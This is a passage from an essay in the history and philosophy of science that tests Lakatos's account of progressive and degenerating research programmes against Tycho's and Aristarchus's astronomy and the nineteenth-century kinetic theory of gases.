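The test also handles Pine's example badly. A stationary earth implies on its own that the stars show no yearly shift, so the missing parallax fails the second condition. But a prediction that needs no further data is bolder than one that does, and it should not get less credit. For retrograde motion, Crupi meets the condition by counting the mere existence of a planet as the other observed fact. If the existence of a star can count in the same way, the missing parallax passes too. Crupi accepts that geocentric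 astronomy can gain support under his test, and gives the phases of Mars as an example. So there was strong evidence on both sides, and the test provides no way to weigh it.

### Which programme Tycho's system belongs to

Crupi answers the complaint about Tycho by arguing that Tycho's system is a version of Ptolemy's. An astronomer can start from a full Ptolemaic model and move the sun to the centre of Mercury's and Venus's epicycles without changing any planet's path round the earth. Both systems therefore share the geocentric core, so if that core does not yield the nine facts, those facts do not strongly support Tycho's system either.

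The result depends on leaving Tycho's main idea, that the planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth, out of his core. A core that includes this idea yields the same facts as Copernicus's, because the relative motions are identical. In a letter that Blair quotes, Tycho presented the system as his own hypothesis, "not one already invented", so taking the core from what its supporter wrote favours including the idea. The nine facts then count against Ptolemy but give no reason to prefer Copernicus to Tycho. Thomason had warned that Lakatos's method requires people to say where one programme ends and another begins, and the result here depends on how they do so.

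Another awkward consequence of Crupi's classification is that geocentric astronomy met Lakatos's conditions for a comeback. Tycho's system of 1588 also implied a full set of phases for Venus, and Museo Galileo notes that Galileo's observations of 1610 fitted it. If the system was a new version of Ptolemy's programme, then that programme made a new prediction that observation later confirmed.

Copernicus's system does explain why the earth's year of 365 days and its distance of 1 fall between the figures for Venus and Mars in the table. If the earth is a planet like the others, its figures have to fit their sequence. In Tycho's system the same figures describe the sun's path round the earth, and nothing requires them to fit.

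### Whether the early Copernicans were lucky

Many historians and philosophers think that the first Copernicans were right by luck, holding a true belief without adequate justification. Crupi traces this view from the French physicist Pierre Duhem through Kuhn to recent work by Graney. Duhem wrote in 1908 that logic had been on the side of Galileo's opponents, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon judged Tycho's system clearly the best available until Newton. The usual argument is that astronomers around 1600 could derive every major celestial phenomenon from either kind of system, so observation could not favour one of them. The historian Noel Swerdlow disagreed, and wrote that Copernicus had quite a lot of very good reasons.

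The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius made the argument from equal derivations in 1581. He wrote that Copernicus's success in accounting for the phenomena was no surprise, since a clever person can always find false premises that lead to a known conclusion. Kepler rejected this reasoning in his first major book, in 1596. He said that a Copernican could "infer one phenomenon from another", and took this as a sign that the theory was true. Crupi reads Kepler's remark as an early statement of use-novelty. Clavius was right that a clever person can devise a theory to fit any set of facts, but the theory will not necessarily connect those facts without further adjustment.

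The charge of luck is therefore wrong about the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy, because Kepler had evidence for Copernicus and could explain why it mattered. The charge is much stronger for the choice between Copernicus and Tycho. In 1600 the case for a moving earth over Tycho's system rested on considerations such as the earth's place in the sequence of planets. The case against it was that astronomers had detected no stellar parallax, that the stars would have to be enormous, and that no physics accounted for a moving earth. An astronomer who weighed all this and sided with Tycho was not unreasonable.

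Pine's distinction between reasons to accept a theory and reasons to pursue it fits this evidence. He thinks astronomers had good reasons not to accept that the earth moves, but would have been irrational not to work on the idea. Lakatos's argument for patience depends only on reasons to pursue a theory, because it concerns what people may reasonably work on.

### Whether Kepler and Newton continued the programme

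Lakatos and Zahar say that Kepler, Galileo and Newton "abandoned" Copernicus's programme rather than developing it (p. 184). In their account, the rough model that Copernicus sketched in a short manuscript, the *Commentariolus*, had early successes. When he completed the system for his book of 1543, he needed ad hoc additions to match everything that Ptolemy explained. Kepler and Galileo therefore went back to the rough model (p. 188). Kepler stopped combining uniform circles and tried to explain the planets' motions by forces centred on the sun. He used Tycho's observations of Mars to show that the orbits are ellipses.

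This account includes a degenerating phase, but if the programme was then abandoned, it never recovered. The claim that it was abandoned is hard to reconcile with Lakatos's view that Soddy's creative shift revived Prout's programme. Kepler's change of plan looks like a similar shift, and the essay on Copernicus does not explain why it would have ended the programme rather than revived it. The claim also fits Galileo poorly, since he never adopted Kepler's ellipses.

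Nugayev (2023), in *The Copernican Long-Awaited Breakthrough*, argues that Kepler, Galileo and Newton continued Copernicus's effort to unite the mathematics of the heavens with the physics of the earth. The programme's hard core also suggests continuity. Copernicans before 1600 held that the earth spins and circles the sun with the other planets, and Kepler kept all of this. Newton changed part of it by letting the sun move slightly round the common centre of gravity, but the earth was still a planet. On this reading, the programme survived and went on to great success.

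Supporters of Copernican astronomy also did more to bring about its success than Prout's supporters had done for his hypothesis. Anyone who watched Venus long enough through a good telescope would have found its phases, and Kepler relied on observations made by Tycho, an opponent of Copernicus's system. But Kepler looked for a force in the sun because he already believed that the planets, including the earth, circle it. If the dozen Copernicans of 1600 had given up because no one could detect stellar parallax, astronomers would probably have fitted the phases of Venus into Tycho's system and waited longer for the laws of planetary motion.

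Still, the episode supports patience with untested predictions more than patience with failed ones. The degenerating phase that Lakatos and Zahar describe consisted of extra circles in a single book, and nobody could yet check its most important new predictions. Kepler, unlike a supporter of Prout's hypothesis in 1886, was not persisting after decades of failed repairs.

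## Heliocentrism between Aristarchus and Copernicus

In the third century BC, some eighteen centuries before Copernicus, Aristarchus of Samos proposed that the earth circles the sun. Lakatos and Zahar say that Copernicus revived Aristarchus's version of an older Greek programme (*Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, p. 182). Almost nobody worked on the idea in the meantime. This gap is awkward for their account, because most of the evidence they count in Copernicus's favour was available to the Greeks.

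### What ancient writers report

Aristarchus was probably born in the 310s BC. The book in which he proposed heliocentrism is lost, and his only surviving book, on the sizes and distances of the sun and moon, does not mention it.

The fullest report of Aristarchus's theory comes from Archimedes, who used it in an exercise about naming very large numbers. Kiwi Hellenist's *Aristarchus and the heliocentric theory* (2024) translates the passage. Aristarchus supposed that the stars and the sun stay still, that the earth moves in a circle with the sun at its centre, and that the earth's orbit is to the sphere of the stars as a sphere's centre is to its surface. Archimedes objected that a centre has no size. He took Aristarchus to mean that the sphere of the stars is as many times wider than the earth's orbit as the ordinary cosmos is wider than the earth. He calculated that a cosmos of that size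 could hold 10⁶³ grains of sand.

Aristarchus presumably made the cosmos so large to explain why nobody sees the stars shift during the year. Archimedes's figures allow the stars to be 10,000 times as far away as the sun. At that distance the earth's motion would shift them by only about 40 seconds of arc, far too little for the Greeks to detect.

Plutarch, writing some three centuries after Archimedes, adds that Aristarchus's earth also turned on its axis. In Plutarch's dialogue *De Facie Quae in orbe Lunae Apparet* (1957 translation), a character jokes that the Stoic philosopher Cleanthes thought the Greeks should prosecute Aristarchus for impiety because he had disturbed "the hearth of the universe". There is no evidence that anyone did, though Cleanthes did write a book called *Against Aristarchus*. Lucio Russo, an Italian physicist and historian, and S. M. Medaglia prefer the wording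 of the manuscripts, in which Aristarchus accuses Cleanthes. Kiwi Hellenist defends the correction that editors usually make, because the accused man in the sentence is from Samos and Cleanthes was from Assos.

In another work, Plutarch says that Aristarchus offered the theory only as a hypothesis, while Seleucus of Seleucia, in the second century BC, declared it true. Historians know of no other ancient supporter by name.

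None of these writers explains why Aristarchus preferred the theory or what he thought about the planets. In his surviving book he calculated that the sun is between six and seven times as wide as the earth (the true figure is about 109), so he may have found it more natural for the smaller body to circle the larger.

On this evidence, heliocentrism after Seleucus was dormant rather than degenerating, because historians know of nobody who produced new versions of it. Medieval Arabic astronomers criticised Ptolemy and sometimes discussed whether the earth might move, but it is unclear how much they knew about the ancient alternatives. Nor had the theory failed a decisive test, since Aristarchus had placed the stars too far away for any shift in their positions to be visible.

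### The Aristarchus puzzle

Crupi, whose chapter in the collection by Frigg and colleagues defends Lakatos and Zahar's view of Copernicus, points out that Aristarchus creates a difficulty for it. In plain terms, his argument has seven premises:

1. Facts that astronomers already knew in 1543, such as Mars always moving backwards at opposition, supported Copernicus's theory better than the geocentric theory that came down from Ptolemy.
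2. The Greeks of Aristarchus's time knew those facts too.
3. The geocentric theory of Aristarchus's time was no better supported than Ptolemy's later one.
4. Aristarchus's theory was essentially the same as Copernicus's.
5. Other things being equal, scientists accept the better-supported of two theories.
6. Other things were equal in Aristarchus's case.
7. Scientists of his time did not accept his theory.

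The first four premises imply that Aristarchus had the better-supported theory, and the next two imply that his contemporaries accepted it. The last premise is that they did not, so at least one of the seven must be false. If the last six are true, the first is false, and Lakatos and Zahar were wrong about Copernicus. Crupi takes the fifth premise almost word for word from the philosopher John Worrall, who proposed it in 1976 as a way to test Lakatos's theory of method against history.

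Lakatos and Zahar came close to noticing the problem. They wrote that the progressive part of the Copernican revolution could have happened at any time between Aristotle and Ptolemy, given a genius like Copernicus (p. 189). Lakatos treated its actual date as a question for psychology and sociology. He also allowed that scientists may fail to accept a better theory because they misread it, cannot get the books, or find that it conflicts with their religion (p. 191). Crupi sees no historical evidence that such outside pressures were strong enough to explain what happened to Aristarchus's theory.

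### Reasons for keeping the earth still

The Greeks had astronomical evidence against the simple heliocentric theory that Archimedes reports. If the earth moved at a steady speed in a circle centred on the sun, all four seasons would last about 91 days. *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (Scholz, 2022) cites lengths attributed to the astronomer Callippus, from 89 days for autumn to 95 for spring. Callippus, who worked in the fourth century BC, had allowed for this by adding spheres to the geocentric system of Eudoxus, in which nested spheres carry the heavenly bodies round the earth. A supporter of Aristarchus could have moved the sun slightly off centre, but that too would have been an adjustment to fit a known fact.

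Aristotle had given three arguments against a moving earth several decades before Aristarchus, two of them from physics. First, he argued that if a force moved the earth, the motion would be unnatural and could not last. If the motion were natural, every piece of the earth would share it, but falling objects do not behave that way. Second, he held that heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, and that the earth is there because its weight has gathered there. Third, the stars show no yearly shift. Aristarchus answered only the third, by proposing that the stars were distant. According to Kiwi Hellenist, nobody resolved the other two until Newton published his laws in 1687.

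These objections make it doubtful that the evidence as a whole favoured Aristarchus's theory. Crupi's first premise rests only on facts about the planets, which he does not weigh against the seasons or the behaviour of falling bodies. A Greek astronomer could have recognised that the planetary evidence favoured Aristarchus and still thought that the total evidence favoured a stationary earth.

Copernicus's theory conflicted with the same physics in 1543, and few astronomers had accepted it by 1600. If it was already better supported than its rivals, then most astronomers failed to accept the better theory for at least two generations. Religion may explain some of their resistance, but Tycho's objections were largely physical and astronomical. The fifth premise is therefore too strong as a claim about what most scientists do within a lifetime or two. This still doesn't explain why nobody in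 antiquity developed Aristarchus's theory as Kepler developed Copernicus's.

Lakatos and Zahar quote Kuhn as saying that "there were no good reasons for taking Aristarchus seriously". They reply in a footnote on page 181 that there were, because the geocentric programme had already degenerated by breaking its own rule of uniform circular motion. They say that off-centre circles, epicycles and the equant broke this rule, but the dates of these devices do not support their argument. Scholz places the first documented work on epicycles after Aristarchus, in the work of Apollonius of Perga, and the earliest surviving account of the equant is Ptolemy's, some four centuries after Aristarchus. Eudoxus's system, which Aristarchus would have known, kept to the rule by using only uniformly rotating spheres.

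Kuhn's remark is still too strong. Eudoxus's spheres keep each planet at a constant distance from the earth, so they could not explain why planets vary in brightness, while a sun-centred system explains this at once. That was a good reason to work on Aristarchus's idea, though not necessarily to accept it. Archimedes, who used the theory in a calculation, and Cleanthes, who wrote a book against it, both took it seriously.

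### Whether Aristarchus had only a sketch

The main advantages of Copernicus's theory came from its treatment of the planets, so if Aristarchus said nothing about the planets, his theory lacked those advantages and the fourth premise is false. Carman (2018) defends this solution in *The first Copernican was Copernicus*, arguing that Aristarchus moved only the earth and either left the planets out or had them circle it.

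Viktor Blåsjö, a historian of mathematics, disputes Carman's argument in Intellectual Mathematics' *Notes on "the difference between Pre-Copernican and Copernican heliocentrism"*. He says Carman's reading implies that Aristarchus wrote a whole treatise for a theory that had the parallax problem and no advantage to offset it. He argues that the geometrical point that either of two bodies may be treated as circling the other was too simple to need a treatise, and that Euclid had already made it. Blåsjö concludes that Aristarchus must have seen some advantage in a central sun, most likely the same ones Copernicus saw.

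However, Blåsjö himself mentions an advantage that does not depend on the planets, namely that the smaller earth would circle the larger sun. Aristarchus could have written his treatise for that reason alone. Blåsjö also says Aristarchus asserted the theory as physical fact, while Plutarch says Aristarchus only supposed it. The surviving evidence does not settle whether Aristarchus had a theory of the planets.

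Scholz argues that the Greeks could at least have developed a heliocentric model of the planets. If Venus and the earth both circle the sun, an astronomer who redraws the same motions with the earth at rest gets a sun that circles the earth and a Venus that circles the moving sun, which is an epicycle on a deferent. For Mars, the same step produces an epicycle larger than its deferent, and swapping the two circles gives the usual arrangement. Scholz then estimates the planets' distances from the sun with geometry available in the third century BC, using planetary positions from 2022 because the ancient observations are lost. With the earth's distance as 1, he gets 0.71 for Venus, 1.41 for Mars, 5.13 for Jupiter and 9.6 for Saturn, all within 8 per cent of the modern values.

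Scholz thinks the Greeks probably invented epicycles in this way, as a translation of the sun-centred picture, though he admits that no surviving text proves it. The historian Otto Neugebauer, whose view is the usual one, called the idea of a central sun "only a useless play on words" without a large store of observations and a method for analysing them. He also thought it unlikely that Aristarchus had a planetary theory, since no surviving author mentions one. Scholz calls this reasoning circular, and it is weak because so few astronomical works of the period survive. But his own calculation shows only that Greek astronomers could have invented epicycles this way.

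If Scholz is right, heliocentrism may have had a poor record before astronomers stopped working on it. The planets depart from steady motion in two ways, and models with a single off-centre circle could not reproduce both. Ptolemy reports that Hipparchus, the leading observer of the second century BC, showed that the planetary models of the time were inadequate. If some of those models were heliocentric, and their makers kept adjusting the theory to fit the data, the programme may have been degenerating when they gave it up.

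### Russo's case for a lost tradition

Crupi's preferred solution is to deny the last premise. Russo holds that astronomers, including Seleucus and Hipparchus, did accept and develop Aristarchus's theory, and that people forgot this work when scientific activity broke off between Hipparchus and Ptolemy. In *The Astronomy of Hipparchus and His Time* (1994), he also proposes that Hipparchus knew the law of inertia and had some form of gravitation theory.

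Only two minor astronomical works survive from the period between Aristarchus and Hipparchus, one by each of them. Russo therefore looks for traces of lost science in later authors who were not astronomers, including Cicero, Vitruvius, Pliny and Plutarch. Crupi gives the example of the Roman philosopher Seneca, who in the first century AD reported that some people said the planets never stop or turn back but only appear to, just as ships under full sail can seem to stand still. Crupi argues that only someone who believed in a moving earth would call the backward motion an illusion, and that the idea would hardly have reached Rome three centuries after Aristarchus unless somebody influential had adopted it.

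The passage is weaker evidence than this suggests. In a geocentric system with epicycles, a planet also never stops moving round its circle. It appears to stand still when it moves along the observer's line of sight, as a ship does when it sails straight towards the shore. A geocentric astronomer could therefore have said much of what Seneca reports. Crupi also cites remarks by Pliny and Cicero that the "wandering stars" do not really wander, but anyone who thought the planets follow regular paths could have said that.

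A passage in Plutarch's dialogue seems to fit Russo's claim about physics. A speaker explains that the moon's rapid motion keeps it from falling, as whirling keeps a stone in a sling, and that each thing follows its natural motion unless something diverts it. But he also contrasts the moon with the earth, which he describes as stationary. Even if the passage preserves lost work on the physics of orbits, it is poor evidence that whoever wrote that work believed in a moving earth.

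Most historians have not accepted Russo's view, as Crupi acknowledges. They usually count Hipparchus as an opponent of a moving earth, and Thomas Heath, who wrote a standard history of Aristarchus, thought this opposition had ended the theory's chances. *Praising Alexandrians to excess*, a Physics World review of Russo's later book, called the book's main claim extraordinary and pointed out that it is hard to prove or disprove because so little survives.

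Russo's solution also creates a new puzzle, as Crupi recognises. If Hellenistic astronomers had developed heliocentrism successfully, Ptolemy should have taken it up in the second century AD. Following Russo, Crupi answers that Ptolemy had to rebuild astronomy after a long interruption, with incomplete texts and no teachers who knew the old work. This may be true, but Ptolemy knew Hipparchus's criticisms of earlier planetary models and argued against a moving earth, mainly because of the behaviour of falling bodies. If this objection was enough to make Ptolemy reject heliocentrism, it could also have been enough for Aristarchus's contemporaries, and we need not suppose a lost tradition.

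### The cost of keeping an idea

Copernicus could take up heliocentrism although nobody had worked on it continuously. In the manuscript of his book he mentioned reports that Aristarchus had believed in a moving earth, but removed the passage before printing. According to Kiwi Hellenist, Copernicus knew little about Aristarchus's theory. Archimedes's account of it was first printed in 1544, the year after Copernicus died. Copernicus probably learned little more from Aristarchus than that someone had held the view, and had to work out the consequences for the planets himself.

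The idea of heliocentrism survived in the works of Archimedes and Plutarch, which scribes would have copied anyway. To keep even a few astronomers working on it, patrons would have had to support dozens of generations, none of whom could have seen the phases of Venus or detected stellar parallax. These astronomers might have improved the theory, but Kepler needed Tycho's unusually accurate observations to find the shape of Mars's orbit. The later success of heliocentrism is therefore a good reason to preserve ideas that nobody is working on, but not to pay people to continue with them.

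A record also has to contain enough detail for later readers to use it. Reports of Aristarchus's theory preserved his conclusion but not his reasons or any calculations he made about the planets. Copying the whole treatise would have cost far less than employing an astronomer and might have saved Copernicus years of work.

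## Atomism and the kinetic theory of gases before 1905

According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of molecules that fly about and collide, and its heat is the energy of their motion. Unlike heliocentrism, which went for centuries without a known supporter, the theory always had physicists working on it, even in the late nineteenth century, when some of their colleagues thought it had run out of results. Lakatos writes that the kinetic theory seemed to lag behind a rival for decades (*Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, p. 70). It overtook the rival when Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski explained Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic particles in a liquid.

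### Chemical atoms and moving molecules

Dalton's atomic theory explained why elements combine in fixed proportions. But Berzelius soon pointed out that chemists could test only the proportions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*. Someone who did not believe in atoms could read H₂O as two standard portions of hydrogen to one of oxygen.

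When chemists began to use formulae for complicated carbon compounds, these were also useful whether or not the letters stood for atoms. Chemists found that chlorine can replace hydrogen in acetic acid in four ways. Three of the products are acids like the original, with chlorine in the proportions 1:2:3, and the fourth is not an acid. They recorded this by writing acetic acid as C₂H₃O₂H, with one hydrogen set apart from the other three.

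Chemical atomism also had a bad period. Dumas's measurements of mercury and sulphur vapour seemed to contradict Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules. In 1836 Dumas said that, if he had his way, he would "erase the word 'atom' from science" (quoted in van Fraassen 2008, *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*). By the 1860s, however, chemists had a consistent set of formulae. Philosophers who say that atomism degenerated late in the century mean the kinetic theory, which describes how molecules move.

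### Maxwell's prediction about viscosity

Daniel Bernoulli published an early version of the kinetic theory in 1738. A molecule that moves twice as fast hits the wall of its container twice as hard and twice as often, so the pressure depends on the square of the speed. For n molecules per unit of volume, each of mass m, with an average squared speed of c²,

P = ⅓nmc²

This agrees with the gas laws if the average kinetic energy, ½mc², is proportional to the absolute temperature. But Bernoulli's successors already knew those laws and had chosen this proportionality to fit them.

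In the 1850s Rudolf Clausius estimated that gas molecules move about as fast as sound. One objection was that the smell of ammonia takes minutes to cross a room. Clausius answered that a molecule keeps colliding with others and changing direction, and the average distance it travels between collisions is called its mean free path. He had to choose a molecular size to match the observed rates of diffusion, so those rates did not yet support the theory.

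James Clerk Maxwell took up the theory in 1859, partly "as an exercise in mechanics", and thought that experiment might well refute it. He found that it had a surprising consequence for viscosity, the internal friction that slows anything moving through a gas. Suppose that one layer of gas slides over another. Molecules wander between the layers and carry momentum with them, which drags the faster layer back. The viscosity η is roughly

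η = ⅓ρcλ

where ρ is the density, c the average speed and λ the mean free path. In a gas half as dense there are half as many molecules to carry momentum, but each travels twice as far between collisions. The two effects cancel, so the viscosity should not depend on the density. A pendulum should meet as much friction in thin air as in ordinary air at the same temperature, at least until the air is so thin that molecules cross the container without colliding.

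Experiments confirmed Maxwell's prediction that a gas's viscosity does not depend on its density. Chalmers (2009), in *Thermodynamics and the Kinetic Theory*, counts the result as a crucial test, because the older picture of a gas as a static array of molecules that repel one another gives no reason why a denser gas should not be more viscous. The prediction was novel by either standard, since nobody knew the fact and Maxwell had not adjusted the theory to obtain it.

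The theory also implied Avogadro's hypothesis. Johannes van der Waals allowed for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, and obtained an equation that described carbon dioxide well even near the point where it liquefies, though it fitted some other gases less well. Josef Loschmidt found a way to estimate how many molecules a gas contains. The mean free path depends on the number and cross-section of the molecules, while the volume of the liquefied gas depends on their number and volume, so the two measurements together give both number and size. Estimates from van der Waals's equation and from the thickness of oil films were of the same order of magnitude.

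In Lakatos's terms, the programme's hard core was that heat is the motion of molecules that obey Newton's laws. Its plan was to model molecules first as tiny elastic balls and then add size, forces and internal structure, much as Newton had built up his models of the planets. The programme was plainly progressive until the mid-1870s.

The simple kinetic theory makes a gas's viscosity proportional to the square root of the absolute temperature, but Maxwell found it proportional to the temperature itself. He adjusted the theory to match by assuming that molecules repel one another with a force inversely proportional to the fifth power of the distance. Because he had chosen the fifth power to fit his measurements, the agreement was no evidence for it.

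### The specific-heat anomaly

The theory's worst difficulty concerned specific heat, the heat needed to warm a gas. A gas has a larger specific heat at constant pressure than at constant volume, because at constant pressure it expands as it warms, and some of the heat goes into pushing back the surroundings. The ratio of the two does not depend on the units or the amount of gas.

The kinetic theory predicts this ratio from the number of independent ways in which a molecule can hold energy, called its degrees of freedom. Maxwell held that collisions share the energy equally among them, a principle known as equipartition. Each degree of freedom then holds ½kT on average, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. A gram-molecule of gas is the amount whose weight in grams equals its molecular weight. It contains N molecules (Avogadro's number), and Nk equals R, the constant in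 the gas law PV = RT. With f degrees of freedom, warming a gram-molecule by one degree at constant volume takes ½fR. At constant pressure it takes another R for the expansion. The ratio is therefore

(½fR + R) / ½fR = 1 + 2/f

A rigid molecule of irregular shape can move in three directions and rotate about three axes. These six degrees of freedom (f = 6) give a predicted ratio of specific heats of 1.33, but the measured ratio was about 1.40 for common gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, whose molecules have two atoms each. Maxwell wrote in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis", however satisfactory its other results.

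*Revival of Kinetic Theory by Clausius* reports that Clausius had approached the same problem from a measured ratio of specific heats, 1.421, and calculated that 0.6315 of a molecule's energy was translational. By equipartition, this fraction should equal three divided by the number of degrees of freedom, which would give a molecule 4.75 of them. A ratio of exactly 1.40 gives a whole number, five, but nobody had an obvious reason for a molecule to have five degrees of freedom.

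In 1876 August Kundt and Emil Warburg measured the ratio of specific heats for mercury vapour, whose molecules are single atoms, and found 1.67. This is the value for three degrees of freedom (f = 3), which describe a ball that can travel but that collisions cannot set spinning. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann and R. Bosanquet independently suggested how to get f = 5. If a molecule consists of two perfectly smooth balls joined together, collisions can turn it end over end in two ways but cannot spin it about the line joining the balls, so only two rotations share the energy with the three directions of travel.

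| Model of the molecule | Degrees of freedom | Predicted ratio | Gas that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ball | 3 | 1.67 | Mercury vapour |
| Two smooth balls, rigidly joined | 5 | 1.40 | Oxygen, nitrogen |
| Rigid body that can rotate about any axis | 6 | 1.33 | Not the common two-atom gases |
| Two smooth balls that also vibrate along the line joining them | 7 | 1.29 | Not the common two-atom gases |
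| Molecule with many vibrations | Large | Close to 1 | Neither group |

The mercury result was a success because the theory had implied a ratio of 1.67 for such a gas before anyone measured it. The choice of f = 5 was more doubtful. Nobody had independent evidence that atoms were perfectly smooth, and those who proposed f = 5 already knew the ratio they needed to explain. The choice also implied that other diatomic gases should give 1.40, but chlorine gives only about 1.33.

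Maxwell pressed a deeper objection. Hot gases emit light at sharply defined wavelengths, and physicists took this to mean that their molecules vibrate in many ways. Each vibration should take its share of the energy and push the ratio of specific heats towards 1. Mercury vapour has such a spectrum too, so even the theory's success with mercury depended on ignoring the vibrations. Maxwell warned in 1877 that these results might force physicists to abandon all their hypotheses and enter a state of "thoroughly conscious ignorance".

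He was right that the theory needed more than a better model of the molecule. According to quantum theory, a vibration can take up energy only in steps. For a nitrogen molecule at room temperature, the first step is about eleven times kT, so collisions hardly ever supply enough energy, and the vibration adds almost nothing to the specific heat. A similar restriction rules out the spin that Boltzmann had excluded by making atoms smooth. In the Einstein Papers' *Kinetic Theory Lecture Notes*, Einstein still derives the correct value, 1.4, from five degrees of freedom, although no physicist could have justified it from Newton's laws.

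### Irreversibility and Boltzmann's replies

Another objection concerned the direction of time. Newton's laws allow any motion of colliding balls to run backwards, but ammonia that has spread through a room never gathers back into its bottle. The second law of thermodynamics generalises such facts into the rule that a quantity called entropy never decreases in an isolated system. If a gas is nothing but molecules obeying Newton's laws, it is hard to explain this one-way behaviour.

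In 1872 Boltzmann seemed to have explained why entropy rises. He defined a quantity, later called H, that depends on how the molecules' speeds are distributed, and proved that collisions can only lower it or leave it unchanged, which matched the rise of entropy. But Loschmidt pointed out in 1876 that reversing the motion of every molecule at once would take the gas back through its earlier states, and H would rise. Boltzmann's proof had assumed that molecules about to collide have unrelated speeds, which is false in the reversed gas.

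Boltzmann replied that the second law describes what is overwhelmingly probable. Molecules can be spread throughout a box in vastly more ways than they can be crowded into one half of it. For just 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the left half is (½)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The reversed motion is possible, but a real gas contains so many more molecules that nobody will ever see it.

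In 1896 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo raised a different objection, based on a theorem of Henri Poincaré. A mechanical system with a fixed amount of energy, confined to a limited space, will almost always return as close as you like to its starting state if you wait long enough. Its entropy must therefore fall again at some point, which the second law forbids. Boltzmann accepted the theorem and said it agreed with his view. He estimated that the number of years a small volume of gas would take to return would have trillions of digits. *The Critical Turn (1895–1899)* places this exchange among several from the period, including a dispute with British physicists over equipartition.

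The replies relied on the randomness of molecular motion, which had been part of Maxwell's theory from the start, so they were not ad hoc in Lakatos's third sense. They also made a new prediction, that entropy should sometimes fall on a small enough scale. Like stellar parallax in Copernicus's system, this prediction was untested. No experiment in the 1890s had shown such a fall, and physicists had not yet found where to look for one. The second law's successes encouraged physicists to take it as exactly true, and those who did could say that Boltzmann was weakening a well-tested law to save a theory that was already in trouble.

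### The rival: thermodynamics

Thermodynamics uses the conservation of energy and the second law to relate quantities such as heat, temperature and pressure, without assuming anything about what matter is made of. Its supporters did well in two areas where atomists had failed.

The density of some gases, such as nitrogen peroxide, changes with temperature in ways that violate the simple gas laws. From 1875 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs treated nitrogen peroxide as a mixture of two gases, NO₂ and N₂O₄, the second twice as dense as the first. He calculated their proportions at each temperature by finding the mixture with the greatest entropy, and experiments by Henri Deville and Louis Troost agreed with his results. Boltzmann produced a molecular account in 1896, but only by fitting his assumptions to the known results.

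The other area was chemical affinity, the tendency of substances to react. In 1882 Hermann von Helmholtz showed that the direction of a reaction depends on the change in entropy as well as energy. Chemists had supposed that reactions go in whichever direction releases the most heat, but some reactions happen by themselves and cool their surroundings.

Thermodynamics had a weakness as a programme, however, because its two laws predict almost nothing without measured facts. Deriving the result that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, for instance, also requires the observation that ice is less dense than water. The kinetic theory could in principle explain such facts as well as use them.

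Some physicists and chemists wanted to do without molecules. Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, wrote in 1872 that science deals only with the connections between appearances, and that whatever we imagine behind them is at most an aid to memory. Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist, promoted energetics, which treated energy as the basic reality. Its supporters split each kind of energy into a capacity and an intensity, which for heat would be entropy and temperature. Van Fraassen notes that this was not enough and that they had to introduce new kinds of energy ad hoc. So the programme ahead of the kinetic theory was the thermodynamics of Gibbs and Helmholtz, whose success does not count as a success for energetics.

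### Whether the kinetic theory degenerated

Lakatos says only that the kinetic theory seemed to be behind its rival. Peter Clark went further in his 1976 essay "Atomism versus thermodynamics", arguing that from about 1880 the kinetic programme degenerated while thermodynamics advanced. He thought the scientists who turned away from molecules had good scientific reasons.

Clark pointed to mathematical difficulties as well as specific heats and Boltzmann's late account of nitrogen peroxide. To describe real gases, physicists had to drop the assumptions that molecules are tiny and that collisions take no time, which made the equations too hard to solve exactly. Different approximations gave conflicting results for diffusion and heat conduction, and nobody could test which was best. Max Planck, himself a theorist, complained at the time that the programme was producing little for the effort physicists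 had put into it.

John Nyhof replied in 1988 that the leading objections were philosophical, and that the theory's record was better than Clark allowed. He stressed that Boltzmann's model gave exactly the right ratios for both mercury and the common two-atom gases. Henk de Regt criticised both Clark and Nyhof in *Philosophy and the kinetic theory of gases* (1996), arguing that philosophical views had influenced the science itself, including how Maxwell and Boltzmann dealt with specific heats.

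Much of this dispute is about why people opposed the theory, which does not settle whether it was degenerating. Mach could have had poor reasons for rejecting a programme that was in decline. Nyhof's point about specific heats is relevant to the theory's record, but it mostly concerns work done by 1877. Whether the theory was degenerating between 1880 and 1905 depends on whether it made new predictions that observation confirmed.

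| Result of 1880–1905 | A confirmed new prediction of the kinetic theory? |
|---|---|
| The osmotic pressure of weak solutions, the pressure that dissolved substances exert on a membrane, obeys the gas laws | Doubtful. The theory explains it if dissolved molecules behave like a gas, but thermodynamics can accommodate it too |
| The widths of spectral lines give molecular speeds that agree with those from diffusion | Yes, when combined with the theory of light |
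| Boltzmann's account of nitrogen peroxide (1896) | No. He fitted it to known results |
| J. J. Thomson's experiments on the electron (1897) | No. They supported a particle theory of matter and electricity, but did not test the theory of gases |

The second result is the strongest. Light from a molecule moving towards the observer appears at a slightly shorter wavelength, and light from one moving away appears at a slightly longer wavelength. At 500 metres a second, the shift is less than two parts in a million. Since the molecules of a glowing gas move in all directions at various speeds, each spectral line should have a small width that depends on those speeds. Nobody had designed the kinetic theory to explain spectral lines, so its agreement with observation was at least use-novel.

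Chalmers concludes that little new evidence for the kinetic theory appeared in the last two decades of the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for atoms grew steadily stronger in the same decades. Both can be right, because much of the new evidence for atoms came from the study of solutions and electricity rather than gases.

Lakatos asks for confirmation only "intermittently", and the spectral lines may meet that standard. "Degenerating" fairly describes the work on specific heats and some of the attempts to describe real gases. For the whole programme, it is safer to say that progress had slowed badly and a rival was ahead. Clark's thesis therefore gives a weaker example of recovery than it first appears, though a stronger one than Copernican astronomy, because a serious prediction of the kinetic theory had failed.

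### How far a Brownian particle wanders

Perrin's *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (1910) begins with a glass of water that looks still, in which a heavy ball sinks straight to the bottom. Under a microscope, a small enough particle in the same water darts about and never stops. The British botanist Robert Brown described this motion in 1827 and found that inorganic particles move this way too, so it does not depend on the particles being alive. Microscopists have also seen it in drops of liquid that had been trapped inside quartz for thousands of years.

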